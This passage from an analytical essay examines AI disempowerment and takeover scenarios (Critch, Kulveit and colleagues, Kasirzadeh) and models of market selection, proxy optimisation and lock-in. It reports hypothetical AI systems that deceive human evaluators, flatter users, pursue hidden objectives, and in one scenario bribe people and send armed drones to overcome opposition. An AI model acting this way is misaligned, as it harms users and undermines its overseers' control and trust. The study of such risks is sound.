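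Critch's different versions of the story prove less than they seem to, because they change the order of events but keep the assumptions that produce the ending. In each version, firms automate whenever it is profitable and regulators always fall behind. A reviewer of Critch's post objected to the first assumption, arguing that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against a firm that automates too much. Critch acknowledges that competition has sometimes raised safety standards.

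### Why a firm would act against its owners

Shareholders need air and water as much as anyone else, so an intent-aligned AI seems to have little reason to run a company in a way that destroys that air and water. It could do the same profitable work while warning the board about the danger and setting aside some of the proceeds to keep people alive. That might take only a very small share of what an automated economy could produce. An AI that kept expanding production regardless would seem to value production for its own sake, a goal no owner gave it. Critch's story allows for this possibility, because he writes that the firms' true objectives are hidden in networks that nobody understands.

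Critch has answered that company boards would gradually give up control. At first, an automated chief executive checks its decisions with the board. These checks slow the company down, so once its rivals drop theirs, the board tells the AI to decide alone. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the checks, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law makes it harder to try. The AI obeys its instructions throughout, yet its decisions suit its owners less and less.

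This explains well how obedient AI could lead to reckless decisions, especially since a company can raise its share price while polluting the air its shareholders breathe. It explains extinction less well. If drinking water were running out, every board would have an urgent reason to stop, and so would every AI that served its board faithfully. Machines that could negotiate thousands of business deals should also be able to negotiate a halt. Extinction in this scenario therefore requires either a failure to agree even when everyone's life is at stake, or AI that has stopped responding to its owners.

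A faster version of the production web drops the claim about demand. In this version, automated organisations take over the economy in little more than a year. They leak secrets to weaken companies' bargaining positions, give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation, and send armed drones to visit political leaders. These systems clearly plan how to overcome human opposition.

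### When institutions no longer need people

According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The paper gives more weight to these institutions' dependence on people. Employers need workers, who then spend their wages. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI can do the work, institutions will have less reason to look after people.

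In the economy, this scenario starts with businesses, which can copy an AI system cheaply and run it around the clock without the payroll taxes and safety rules that apply to human employees. If students and employers expect machines to take over a job soon, they stop investing in the skills for it, so fewer people are later able to do it. As wages fall, people have less money to spend and less influence over what companies produce. The scenario therefore gradually removes consumer demand as one of the safeguards.

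Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In an invented example, people direct 90% of all spending and AI systems direct 10%. If the human part grows by 2% a year and the AI part by 20%, after twenty years people will be spending almost 50% more but directing only about 26% of the total. They will be richer but have less influence, which is relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI systems outbid people for land and energy, or if companies stop producing things that people need because other customers pay better.

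In culture, consumers play a larger part. AI companions offer more patience and affection than most people can get from each other, and AI can produce songs and stories to suit individual tastes. A/B tests have already helped make online content more addictive, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to find people's weaknesses faster. They also think AI could make it easier for harmful ideologies to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers used to have trouble spreading because it needed living people to pass it on, but AI systems could pass it on without them.

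One example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their products to prevent such imitation. The case supports the idea that AI can help a cultural pattern spread, but it also shows companies stopping one they didn't want.

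In the third part of the scenario, governments adopt AI to save money and keep up with rival states. Kulveit and colleagues compare these governments with those funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to attack their own people, but an automated force would remove that protection. Better surveillance could also let governments stop protests before they began.

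Each of these losses makes the others worse. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying against limits to it. Attempts to help can also backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, those people can still buy things, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from one institution to another. They think the loss could become effectively irreversible, but they leave the question of when that would happen to future research.

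This scenario fits the claim about demand better than the other two do, because every AI system in it can do exactly what it was told. However, an automated army with no aims of its own would make its commanders stronger, and an automated company would make its owners richer. The result might be a dictatorship or an extremely unequal society, with a few people still in charge. Humanity as a whole would lose control only if the owners and commanders lost it too.

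Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen because AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise, and because those who insist on supervising it will fall behind. They also cite an argument that wealth is not enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. The English aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But in that example one human elite replaced another, which falls far short of showing that everyone can lose power to machines.

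In the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" account, as Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, AI causes many lesser harms that slowly weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. The harms include manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and violations of people's rights. No single harm would have been enough to cause the collapse. Customer demand could explain some of them, such as manipulation by assistants that keep customers engaged. It explains much less about an attack with a biological weapon, which requires somebody who wants to cause harm. Nobody has to aim at the collapse, but the account covers many causes besides the market.

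### The missing resistance

Jedlička objects that the societies described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues put up little resistance as they slide towards disaster. He says that all the feedback in their scenarios makes the danger worse, while real societies also produce feedback that slows harmful change. People interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for limits on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks resistance could grow, because AI threatens skilled professionals who may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

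He also doubts that the whole world would follow the same path. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls companies more tightly. These differences make it less likely that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way and at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that if some countries hold back to protect their citizens, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least control. Who is right depends largely on how much a country would lose by holding back.

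Jedlička's criticism is a little too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, taxes and cultural opposition to AI, and they explain why each might fail. But they assume these efforts would fail more than they show it, and they say little about how political movements arise or win. Their scenario would be more convincing if it included a serious attempt at resistance and showed why it was defeated.

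But resistance may not succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and that a government which crushes a revolt can end up stronger. People whose livelihoods depend on AI companies would also have reason to oppose restrictions, and so might people attached to AI companions. Their opposition makes Critch's civil war easier to imagine. Jedlička adds that fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". This might prevent the disaster that people feared, but it could also be violent.

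### Consumers and business buyers

Businesses that want to cut costs or work faster drive the production web and the economic part of gradual disempowerment. Consumers mostly keep these processes going by buying cheap goods. Their own tastes matter most in the cultural part of gradual disempowerment. Christiano's story includes consumers, investors and public officials. Competition between governments drives the automation of the state. The most extreme endings come mainly from decisions by businesses and governments, so "customer demand" is a misleading label for all of these causes together.

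The difference affects whether people would resist. Unlike a user who enjoys a chatbot's flattery, a worker who loses a job to a machine knows that something is wrong and can join a union or vote for a party that promises to help. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest against the scenarios with the most extreme outcomes and weaker against the slow harms from pleasing consumers.

The scenarios would be most dangerous in combination. If AI products that people enjoy made them less able to understand what was happening, or less willing to act together, the products would also weaken opposition to automation in companies and governments. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that such influences pass between culture, the economy and the state. Demand alone would lead to catastrophe in this way only if the products weakened political resistance on a large scale and kept doing so after people had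 started to lose their jobs.

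## Mathematical models of selection without intention

A trait can spread through a market without anyone wanting it to. Suppose an assistant comes in two versions that differ only in how much they flatter. The flattering version starts with 1% of users and grows 5% a month faster than its rival, so the ratio of its users to its rival's starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.05 each month. It reaches half the market after t months, where 1.05ᵗ = 99, which gives about 94 months. If it grows 20% a month faster, it takes about 25 months.

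With the smaller advantage, the flattering version has less than 10% of users after four years, but it passes 50% within the next four. Henrich (2001) found that models consistently produce this S-shaped curve when people copy one another selectively, and the curve is also typical of real innovations. Useful products follow the same curve, so its shape can't be used to tell whether a product is harmful.

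Each user in this example may just pick the assistant that is nicer to talk to. The outcome would be the same even if they all thought widespread flattery was bad for society. But the example assumes that the advantage lasts for years and that nobody changes either version in the meantime.

### The Price equation

Around 1970, the population geneticist George Price derived an equation that allows for such changes:

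Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the amount of a trait in a product, such as flattery on a scale from 0 to 1. The product's fitness, w, is the number of users it will have in the next round for each user it has now. A bar marks an average, so Δz̄ is the change in average flattery from one round to the next.

The first term, the covariance Cov(w, z), measures selection. It is positive if more flattering products tend to gain more users. The second term measures changes made in copying. Δz is the difference in flattery between a product and its successor, and E is the average over all products. Dividing by average fitness, w̄, removes the effect of overall market growth.

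Suppose half the products have a flattery of 0.2 and a fitness of 0.9, while the other half have a flattery of 0.8 and a fitness of 1.1. Average flattery is 0.50. After one round the more flattering half has 55% of the market, so if every successor is identical to its predecessor, average flattery rises to 0.53. If developers cut the flattery of every successor by 0.05, the average falls to 0.48. A cut of 0.03 would cancel the effect of selection and keep the average at 0.50.

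The second term therefore includes deliberate correction by developers, and the dispute over whether AI is a domesticated species is partly about how large that correction will be. Boudry and Friederich expect people to correct what they don't like, while Hendrycks expects competition to stop them. The term can also be positive. If a firm trains each version on users' approval, each may flatter users more than the last, and copying and selection then both increase flattery.

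Corrections count in proportion to fitness. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains that a parent that reproduces little contributes little to the average change between parents and offspring. Similarly, a careful firm with few users has little effect on what most people experience. In the example, if only the developers of the less flattering products cut flattery by 0.05, average flattery still rises, to about 0.508. If only the developers of the more flattering products do so, it rises to about 0.503.

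Correction may also drive away a firm's users. If fitness depends on flattery, a developer that cuts flattery from 0.8 to 0.2 goes from gaining users to losing them, unless it has other advantages or its rivals make the same cut.

Selection is limited because it depends on variation among products. Once the flattering products have 90% of the market, selection adds only about 0.01 to average flattery per round, and even a small correction can outweigh it. Selection alone cannot push the average above 0.8, the level of the most flattering product on sale. The average can rise further only if a person or a training process produces a more flattering product.

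### When AI systems design their successors

The Price equation covers one round at a time. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) studies what happens over many rounds if AI programs design their own successors and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. Each program produces successors as its code determines, and the model does not attribute intentions to it.

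Fitness does not have to rise in this model, because a successful program can have poor successors. In an invented example, one design multiplies by 1.5 each round, but only 60% of its successors work, so the number of working descendants shrinks by 10% a round. Another design multiplies by only 1.1, but 95% of its successors work, so it grows by 4.5% a round and eventually takes over. The design customers like best today may therefore not be the one that spreads in the long run.

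Harris gets a firmer result by also assuming that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which produces only exact copies of itself. Average fitness then approaches the highest level any program can reach, because locking keeps good designs from being lost.

He next divides fitness into a part that comes from real capability and a part that comes from deceiving human evaluators. If the two parts add together and evolve independently, the population approaches the maximum of both, even when the reward for deception is small. Flattery would fit this model if users gave high ratings both to answers that help them and to those that merely please them.

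The result applies over unlimited time and gives no timescale, so the market could change before a small reward has its effect. The result also holds only if deception increases fitness. If many users left after discovering deception, it would lower fitness and selection would work against it. The model doesn't allow AI systems to communicate or people to change their behaviour in response.

Harris suggests that automatic tests would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators, although programs might still exploit flaws in the tests. Such tests would be easier to arrange in a laboratory than in a market, where customers will keep relying on their own judgment.

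### Copying the successful and the popular

Customers also learn from each other. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson began to model this kind of learning in the 1980s. Their work included prestige bias, the tendency to copy people whom others admire. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits them with showing that it can lead to a runaway process, in which people build ever larger mansions for much the same reason that peacocks evolved large tails.

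Prestige bias can spread harmful habits along with useful ones, because it is hard to tell which of a successful person's habits led to the success. Someone who admires a rich entrepreneur may copy her long hours, diet and choice of chatbot. Richerson and Boyd argue, in a passage quoted in *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, that some beliefs help people gain prestige and wealth but also lead them to have fewer children, and that these beliefs spread because people imitate the prestigious. They call this maladaptive only in the biological sense of leaving fewer descendants, so a couple with one child may still be perfectly happy.

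Whether copying prestigious people does good depends on how closely prestige follows real success. According to *Formalising prestige bias*, beneficial traits accumulate when prestige and success go together. But prestige often doesn't match success. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* describes research in Fijian villages, where people preferred to learn from those they perceived as successful, who were not necessarily the most successful.

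Copying the majority favors whichever product is already common. Suppose each new user looks at three existing users and chooses the assistant that most of them have. If 60% of existing users have the flattering version, about 65% of new users will choose it, and it will eventually take over. If only 1% have it, about 0.03% of new users will choose it. Conformity can therefore keep a harmful product in place once it is common, but it also prevents a harmful newcomer from spreading. In the growth example, the flattering version could not have risen from 1% if people had copied the majority this way.

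According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution*, Boyd and Richerson think the benefits of learning from people other than one's parents outweigh the costs overall, partly because useful inventions can spread quickly. Their work shows that harmful practices can spread through ordinary learning, but not that most of what spreads is harmful.

In medicine, ordinary learning often fails. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, modelled how home remedies spread when sick people use them in front of others. A remedy that doesn't work keeps its user sick for longer, so more people see it. But users are also more likely to give up on it, so how well it spreads depends on which effect is larger.

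In the simplest version of the model, a remedy's fitness is the number of people each user converts. Tanaka and colleagues assume that a sick person converts 12 people a year and that the illness normally lasts two months, which means a recovery rate of six a year. The abandonment rates in this example are invented, and the calculation ignores deaths. If users abandon a useless remedy at a rate of two a year, they demonstrate it for an eighth of a year on average and make 1.5 converts each, so the remedy spreads. If a good remedy doubles the recovery rate to 12 a year and users abandon it at a rate of only 0.5 a year, they make 0.96 converts each, and the remedy dies out. The useless remedy would also die out if users abandoned it six times as fast.

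Effective remedies do better if people continue to show them to others after recovering, or if the illness keeps coming back. They also do better when people quickly abandon remedies that don't work.

Some AI products may face a similar trade-off. A companion app might lose a lonely user by helping them make friends. If it leaves them lonely, they could keep subscribing and might recommend it to others. The comparison is weaker for an assistant that people use for a new task every day, because each success gives them a reason to return. It is also weaker because people in the model copy remedies without judging how well they work for others, while software buyers can read reviews and run tests.

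*How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* treats bad medicine as an exception to the general reliability of cultural knowledge. The results of a medical decision often come late or depend on chance, and the same may be true of an AI assistant's effect on its user's judgment.

### Careless laboratories

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, modelled a community of 100 laboratories whose work deteriorates although they all mean well and never cheat. The laboratories test new hypotheses, one in ten of which is true, and can publish only positive results. A laboratory that puts more effort into its methods makes fewer mistakes but completes fewer studies.

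At each step, an old laboratory closes and a new one opens. The program picks ten laboratories at random, and the new one copies the methods of the one that has gained the most from publishing, sometimes with a small random change that is as likely to raise effort as to lower it. In terms of the Price equation, nobody corrects the methods as they pass from one laboratory to the next.

Under the model's settings, carelessness is an advantage because it lets a laboratory publish more findings. Over 1,000 steps, a careful laboratory carries out about 625 studies and mistakes 5% of false hypotheses for true ones. It publishes about 78 findings, of which 28 are false. A careless laboratory carries out 765 studies with an error rate of 20%, and publishes about 199 findings, of which 138 are false. It also makes slightly more true discoveries than the careful laboratory, so counting discoveries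 would not reveal its carelessness.

Over a million steps of the model, effort falls sharply and false findings become more common. When effort reaches its minimum, laboratories mistake two-thirds of false hypotheses for true ones, and almost nine in ten of their new findings are false. This can happen without any scientist responding to the incentive, because copying successful laboratories is enough to produce the decline.

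Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat each other's studies. If a finding failed to replicate, the laboratory that had published it lost 100 times what it had gained. Effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were repeats. With enough checking, careful laboratories earned more on average. But a few careless ones escaped detection by luck and published more than anyone else, and new laboratories copied the ones that published the most.

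The model contained a mistake. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kohrt's team rebuilt it from the written description, at first without help from its creators. They reproduced four of the five main results. The fifth came from a version in which laboratories could evolve to repeat more or fewer studies, but the original program ignored each laboratory's own rate and always used the starting rate of 1%. In the rebuilt model, repeats rose to nearly 100% of studies because careless repeats were easy to publish, then declined as careless new research became more rewarding, and effort still collapsed. In their correction (2023), Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge the error and leave the conclusion unchanged.

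The evidence from real science is weaker than the simulation result. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. For small effects in the social and behavioural sciences, power averaged 24%. It did not improve between 1960 and 2011, despite decades of criticism, but it didn't fall either, so the data don't show selection making methods worse. Smaldino and McElreath also note that many scientists do rigorous work, partly because publishing a lot is rarely the only way to succeed.

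In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) looked for remedies. Better peer review did little to improve laboratories' methods unless it was almost perfect. Very good peer review kept false findings out of journals, but the laboratories remained as careless as before. Changing who received money worked better. In many cases, awarding grants by lottery only to laboratories that mistook no more than 30% of false hypotheses for true ones reduced the share of false findings by 60% compared with a lottery open to everyone.

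For AI products, this suggests that a modest minimum standard could do a lot of good if it determined which firms earned money. But the funders in the model know every laboratory's error rate, and rigorous methods don't slow a laboratory down, although they did in the 2016 version. A regulator would have to measure harm that firms and users may not notice, and a safer product might cost more or please its users less.

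### Machine culture

In most of these models, people copy people. In 2023, Levin Brinkmann and colleagues used the term "machine culture" for a world in which machines also take part. As *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises the idea, machines can create cultural variants, pass them on and select among them. A chatbot can suggest a phrase, a user can put it in an email, and a recommender system can determine how many people see an article that contains it.

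*Technohybridism* compares changes in language to an invisible hand. Speakers choose words to be understood, and together they change the language without meaning to. Text from AI systems now affects this process too. People and institutions still do much of the selecting, and the paper stresses the need to separate changes caused by machines from those that would have happened anyway. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that people's preferences also shape how machines behave. A taste for flattery could therefore be reinforced twice, once when firms train models on users' ratings and again when users get used to the result.

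Experiments have so far provided better evidence that AI can spread useful ideas. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann et al., 2025) combined a simulation with an experiment in which people passed on problem-solving strategies. Strategies discovered by a machine could survive in the human population, provided that people could learn them and recognise their advantage.

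The experiment supports the claim that machines can change culture permanently, but not that the change would be harmful, because it did not test a strategy with an obvious appeal and a hidden harm, such as flattery.

### Fitness differences and the limits of harm

None of these models uses a measured difference in fitness between real AI products. In the growth example, the flattering version would take more than 38 years to grow from 1% of users to half the market with an advantage of 1% a month, compared with two years with an advantage of 20%. Published product tests don't show which figure is more realistic. The test by Han and colleagues, for example, compared heart reactions rather than growth in users.

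In *Not By Genes Alone* (2005), Richerson and Boyd wrote that researchers scarcely knew how much each force contributed to real cases of cultural change, since several usually act at once. Good records can help researchers estimate these contributions. *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022) uses the Price equation to estimate the forces behind changes in the rules of online communities. It treats the equation's second term as the effect of chance, but for AI products much of that term would come from developers' decisions. AI companies have the records of versions and users that a similar study would need. Economic models add other influences on growth, such as network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it.

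The models also don't determine how bad the harm could become. Under Harris's assumptions, if a program's average usefulness varies smoothly with its fitness, usefulness settles at whatever level goes with the highest fitness, which could be good or bad for people. If a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, average usefulness would be a poor guide to the risk, because the expected harm could be enormous even if almost every program were safe.

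Averages are better suited to harms that simply add up across separate users, such as bad advice. They don't show whether millions of flattered users would also become worse at noticing when their government or employer was failing them. A model could include such an effect, but modelers would have to estimate its size from evidence about people.

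## Economic models of competition and lock-in

Evolutionary models show how a small advantage spreads but explain little about its source, which in a market is mostly profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that markets can select profitable behaviour even if no firm knows which behaviour is profitable. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might take them for good planners. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of travel changes even though no traveller has changed course.

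Firms that make a profit survive and firms that lose money disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than their rivals, and as those rivals fail, the average firm becomes more mechanised. An economy could come to rely on AI in the same way, without any manager planning it. Alchian thought real firms also act deliberately, by copying what has worked for others and trying new things. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and profit to natural selection.

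To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, who may all be bad. Even long survival is weak evidence that a firm is well run, because it can result from luck. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years of eight-hour days, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

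Profit therefore selects products that are good for customers only if customers can tell which products are good and are free to leave the bad ones.

### What a proxy leaves out

A firm that tests its product for revenue or engagement keeps the changes that raise that metric. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to whatever the metric omits. In the model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The person gives a machine a proxy that covers only some of these attributes, and the machine keeps raising the proxy until it can go no higher.

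If this process settles down, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its lowest possible level, because if one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a better score.

Their example is a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 2 units each of revenue and quality and 6 each of variety and well-being, a total of 16. The designer tells it to maximise a proxy, revenue plus quality. It may pass through a state in which all four are at 5, which gives the highest possible total, 20. But the proxy is only 10 there, so the system continues until revenue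 and quality each reach about 7.1 and variety and well-being fall to zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

The theorem describes where the process ends, so it doesn't require a machine that plans. It would apply equally to a firm that keeps the versions with better test results, as long as the tests push the score to its maximum. Firms often stop sooner, as the Meta team behind the chatbot characters did when it capped its preference score. Firms also have a reason to protect some neglected attributes, because a product that becomes noticeably worse loses sales. The attributes most at risk are those that customers don't notice or don't connect with the product.

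Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the stronger result that optimisation eventually pushes total value below any given level if two more conditions hold. First, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad, a condition they call compactness. Second, at least one neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. In his example, people value happiness, x, and beauty, y, neither of which can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best mix is about 3.3 of each, a total of 6.6. Maximising happiness alone produces about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. A world that starts with 3 of each therefore ends up worse, but one that starts with 2 of each ends up slightly better. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't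 guarantee harm. It also excludes every case with a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can clearly fail there too.

Neth suggests a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some neglected attribute is above its minimum today and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. If it holds, optimising the proxy completely leaves people worse off than when they started. The condition is plausible for people's ability to think for themselves, since few would give up all of it for any amount of convenience. However, as Neth acknowledges, the theorem covers only the end of the process, not its speed. A market might take centuries to reach that end, or stop long before it.

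One remedy is to change the proxy in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy made of the attributes people currently care about most can improve matters for a while, if the machine wastes nothing. People can then replace the proxy, as long as the machine doesn't change the world faster than they can react. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute that matters, and people use proxies because they can't do that. He prefers to stop optimising whenever things get worse, but somebody still has to notice the decline, which may come late or have several possible causes. In a market, customers can do something similar by leaving a product that has got worse.

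### When rivals keep each other honest

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition can protect users even if every provider has bad incentives. In their example, a doctor consults several AI systems, each favouring one manufacturer's drugs. No single system is trustworthy, but each drug has only one manufacturer, so if all the relevant manufacturers offer a system, the biases cancel out and the average of the systems' preferences matches the doctor's own.

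In the general model, a user chooses an action, and everyone's utility from it lies between 0 and 1. Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted average of the providers' utilities, plus a constant, is always within ε of the user's utility. Nobody has to know the weights. Each provider settles on a way of answering, and the user tests them all and picks the best one. In equilibrium, meaning that no provider can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the user's utility is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned AI would give her.

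To see why, suppose she were getting less than that. Any provider could then win her as a customer by behaving as a perfectly aligned AI would. In equilibrium no provider wants to do this, so each must gain at least as much from the current outcome as from the aligned one. The weighted average of their utilities must then be at least as high in the current outcome. But that average is almost the same as her own utility, so she can't be losing more than 2ε.

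Collina and colleagues tested whether such a weighted average is easy to find. In one experiment, a language model with a fixed prompt represented the user and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios, while the same model with 100 reworded prompts represented the imperfect providers. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single provider. In predicting real people's average film ratings, it had about 71% less. An unweighted average predicted the film ratings worse than the best single provider did, so the weights matter. In survey data, mixtures of nine language models also matched individual Americans' opinions better than any one model did.

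They also simulated the competition itself, with up to six providers. The user never did worse than the theorem predicts, and in most cases she gained a lot when a second provider joined the first. These results support the mathematics, but the errors made by reworded copies of one prompt are likely to partly cancel, while the incentives of companies that sell the same kind of product may not.

Suppose every provider's utility equals the user's, plus 0.3 whenever she keeps chatting instead of going to bed. Every weighted average of the providers' utilities then contains the same extra 0.3. Adjusting the constant can at best split this error evenly between the two choices. That makes ε equal to 0.15, so the theorem guarantees only that she will lose no more than 0.3. Adding more providers with the same incentive would not improve this guarantee.

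Collina and colleagues show that a large enough group of providers will satisfy their condition if each one aims to serve the user's interests and its errors are independent of the others'. With ten possible actions and ten possible states of the world, however, their formula requires 415 providers to be 95% sure that ε is at most 0.1. Fewer might be enough in practice, but no number would be enough if all the providers erred in the same direction.

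The theorem also assumes that the user judges the providers correctly. One version allows for random mistakes, as long as she usually picks the better option, but not for consistent ones, such as mistaking flattery for help. If she made a consistent mistake, she would not choose a provider that behaved like a perfectly aligned AI, so the first step of the proof would fail. Competition would then push providers towards what she believes is good for her.

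### How an early lead becomes permanent

Competition also fails if it is too hard for customers to leave. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that when a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it (increasing returns), chance events can commit a whole market to a technology that may not be the best.

Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each buyer values their favourite 2 units more than the other, and every earlier adopter adds 0.1 units to a technology's value. Once A is more than 2/0.1 = 20 adopters ahead, its lead is worth more than 2 units, so even buyers who prefer B choose A. From then on everyone buys A, so its lead keeps growing and B never recovers.

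Until that point, the lead goes up and down like a gambler's winnings in a coin-tossing game. One technology is certain to lead by 21 eventually. If buyers stick with their favourite in a tie, this takes 441 buyers on average, and each technology is equally likely to win.

*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives a formula for each technology's chance of winning when more buyers prefer one of them. If 55% of buyers prefer A and each adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value for later buyers, A wins about 98.5% of the time. If each adopter adds 0.5, a lead of five adopters is enough to lock in the market, and A's chance falls to about 73%. Luck therefore matters most when the benefit of using a widely adopted technology is large compared with buyers' own preferences.

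The winning product can be worse for everyone than its rival would have been. In an invented example, product A is worth 10 units at first and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while product B is worth 9 and gains 0.3. Every buyer chooses A. After 20 purchases A is worth 12, but B would have been worth 15 if the same people had bought it. The next buyer still compares 12 with 9 and chooses A. A small subsidy for B no longer has any effect, and one large enough to change buyers' choices may drive out A instead. An earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), compared the choice of subsidy to a razor's edge.

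Competing technologies can share a market when there are no increasing returns. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out, which leaves room for other sources. Two technologies can also share a market if the benefits of popularity level off.

AI assistants probably have weaker increasing returns than the technologies that fit the model best. A chatbot works well even if it has only one user, whereas a messaging app is useless if nobody else has it, and people may stay on a social network they dislike because their friends are there. More users do help a chatbot indirectly, by bringing in revenue, conversations to train on and add-ons from other companies. The model also assumes that buyers never switch, but a chatbot subscriber can cancel at the end of the month.

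Even strong network effects don't make a lead safe. The Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns* cites Facebook as an example of a company that got ahead and went on to dominate, but Facebook first had to overtake Myspace, which had been the larger network.

### Songs and keyboards

The best experimental evidence on luck and popularity comes from music. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website, the Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download those they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

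In the worlds with download counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so, and different songs succeeded in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of downloads. One song, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts, but came first in one world and 40th in another. Quality limited the effect of luck, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

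Two of the researchers, Salganik and Watts, later showed visitors false counts that reversed the songs' real popularity. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) reported that most songs kept some of their false success or failure, but the very best recovered in the long run. People also downloaded fewer songs overall. A misleading reputation can therefore last a long time, even when people can hear for themselves whether they like a song. It is harder for people to notice an assistant's effect on their judgment.

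The standard example of technological lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to keep his typewriter's typing bars from jamming. The Remington sewing-machine factory made about a thousand of these typewriters, employers bought them, typists learned the layout, and other manufacturers copied it. The Dvorak layout of 1932 was reportedly 35% faster but was never widely adopted. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economic historian Paul David, made the case famous. It cited US Navy experiments suggesting that the cost of retraining a typist on Dvorak would be recovered within ten days of full-time work.

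Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, disputed that Dvorak was much better than QWERTY. They found serious flaws in the Navy's report and evidence that August Dvorak, who held the patent on the layout, had been involved in the tests. In a 1956 study for the American government, typists needed more than 25 days of training on Dvorak to regain their old speed. When training continued, typists practising QWERTY improved more than the Dvorak group. Ergonomic research found that Dvorak's advantage was only a few per cent. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that any large employer could have made money by retraining its typists if the training really paid for itself within days.

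Their criticism weakens the best-known example without refuting Arthur's model, because people can be locked into a keyboard layout that is only slightly worse. The criticism does suggest that a large and obvious loss seldom lasts, since somebody can profit by ending it. This reasoning is weaker for hidden losses, because a company has little to gain from fixing a harm that customers don't know they have.

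### Switching between AI products

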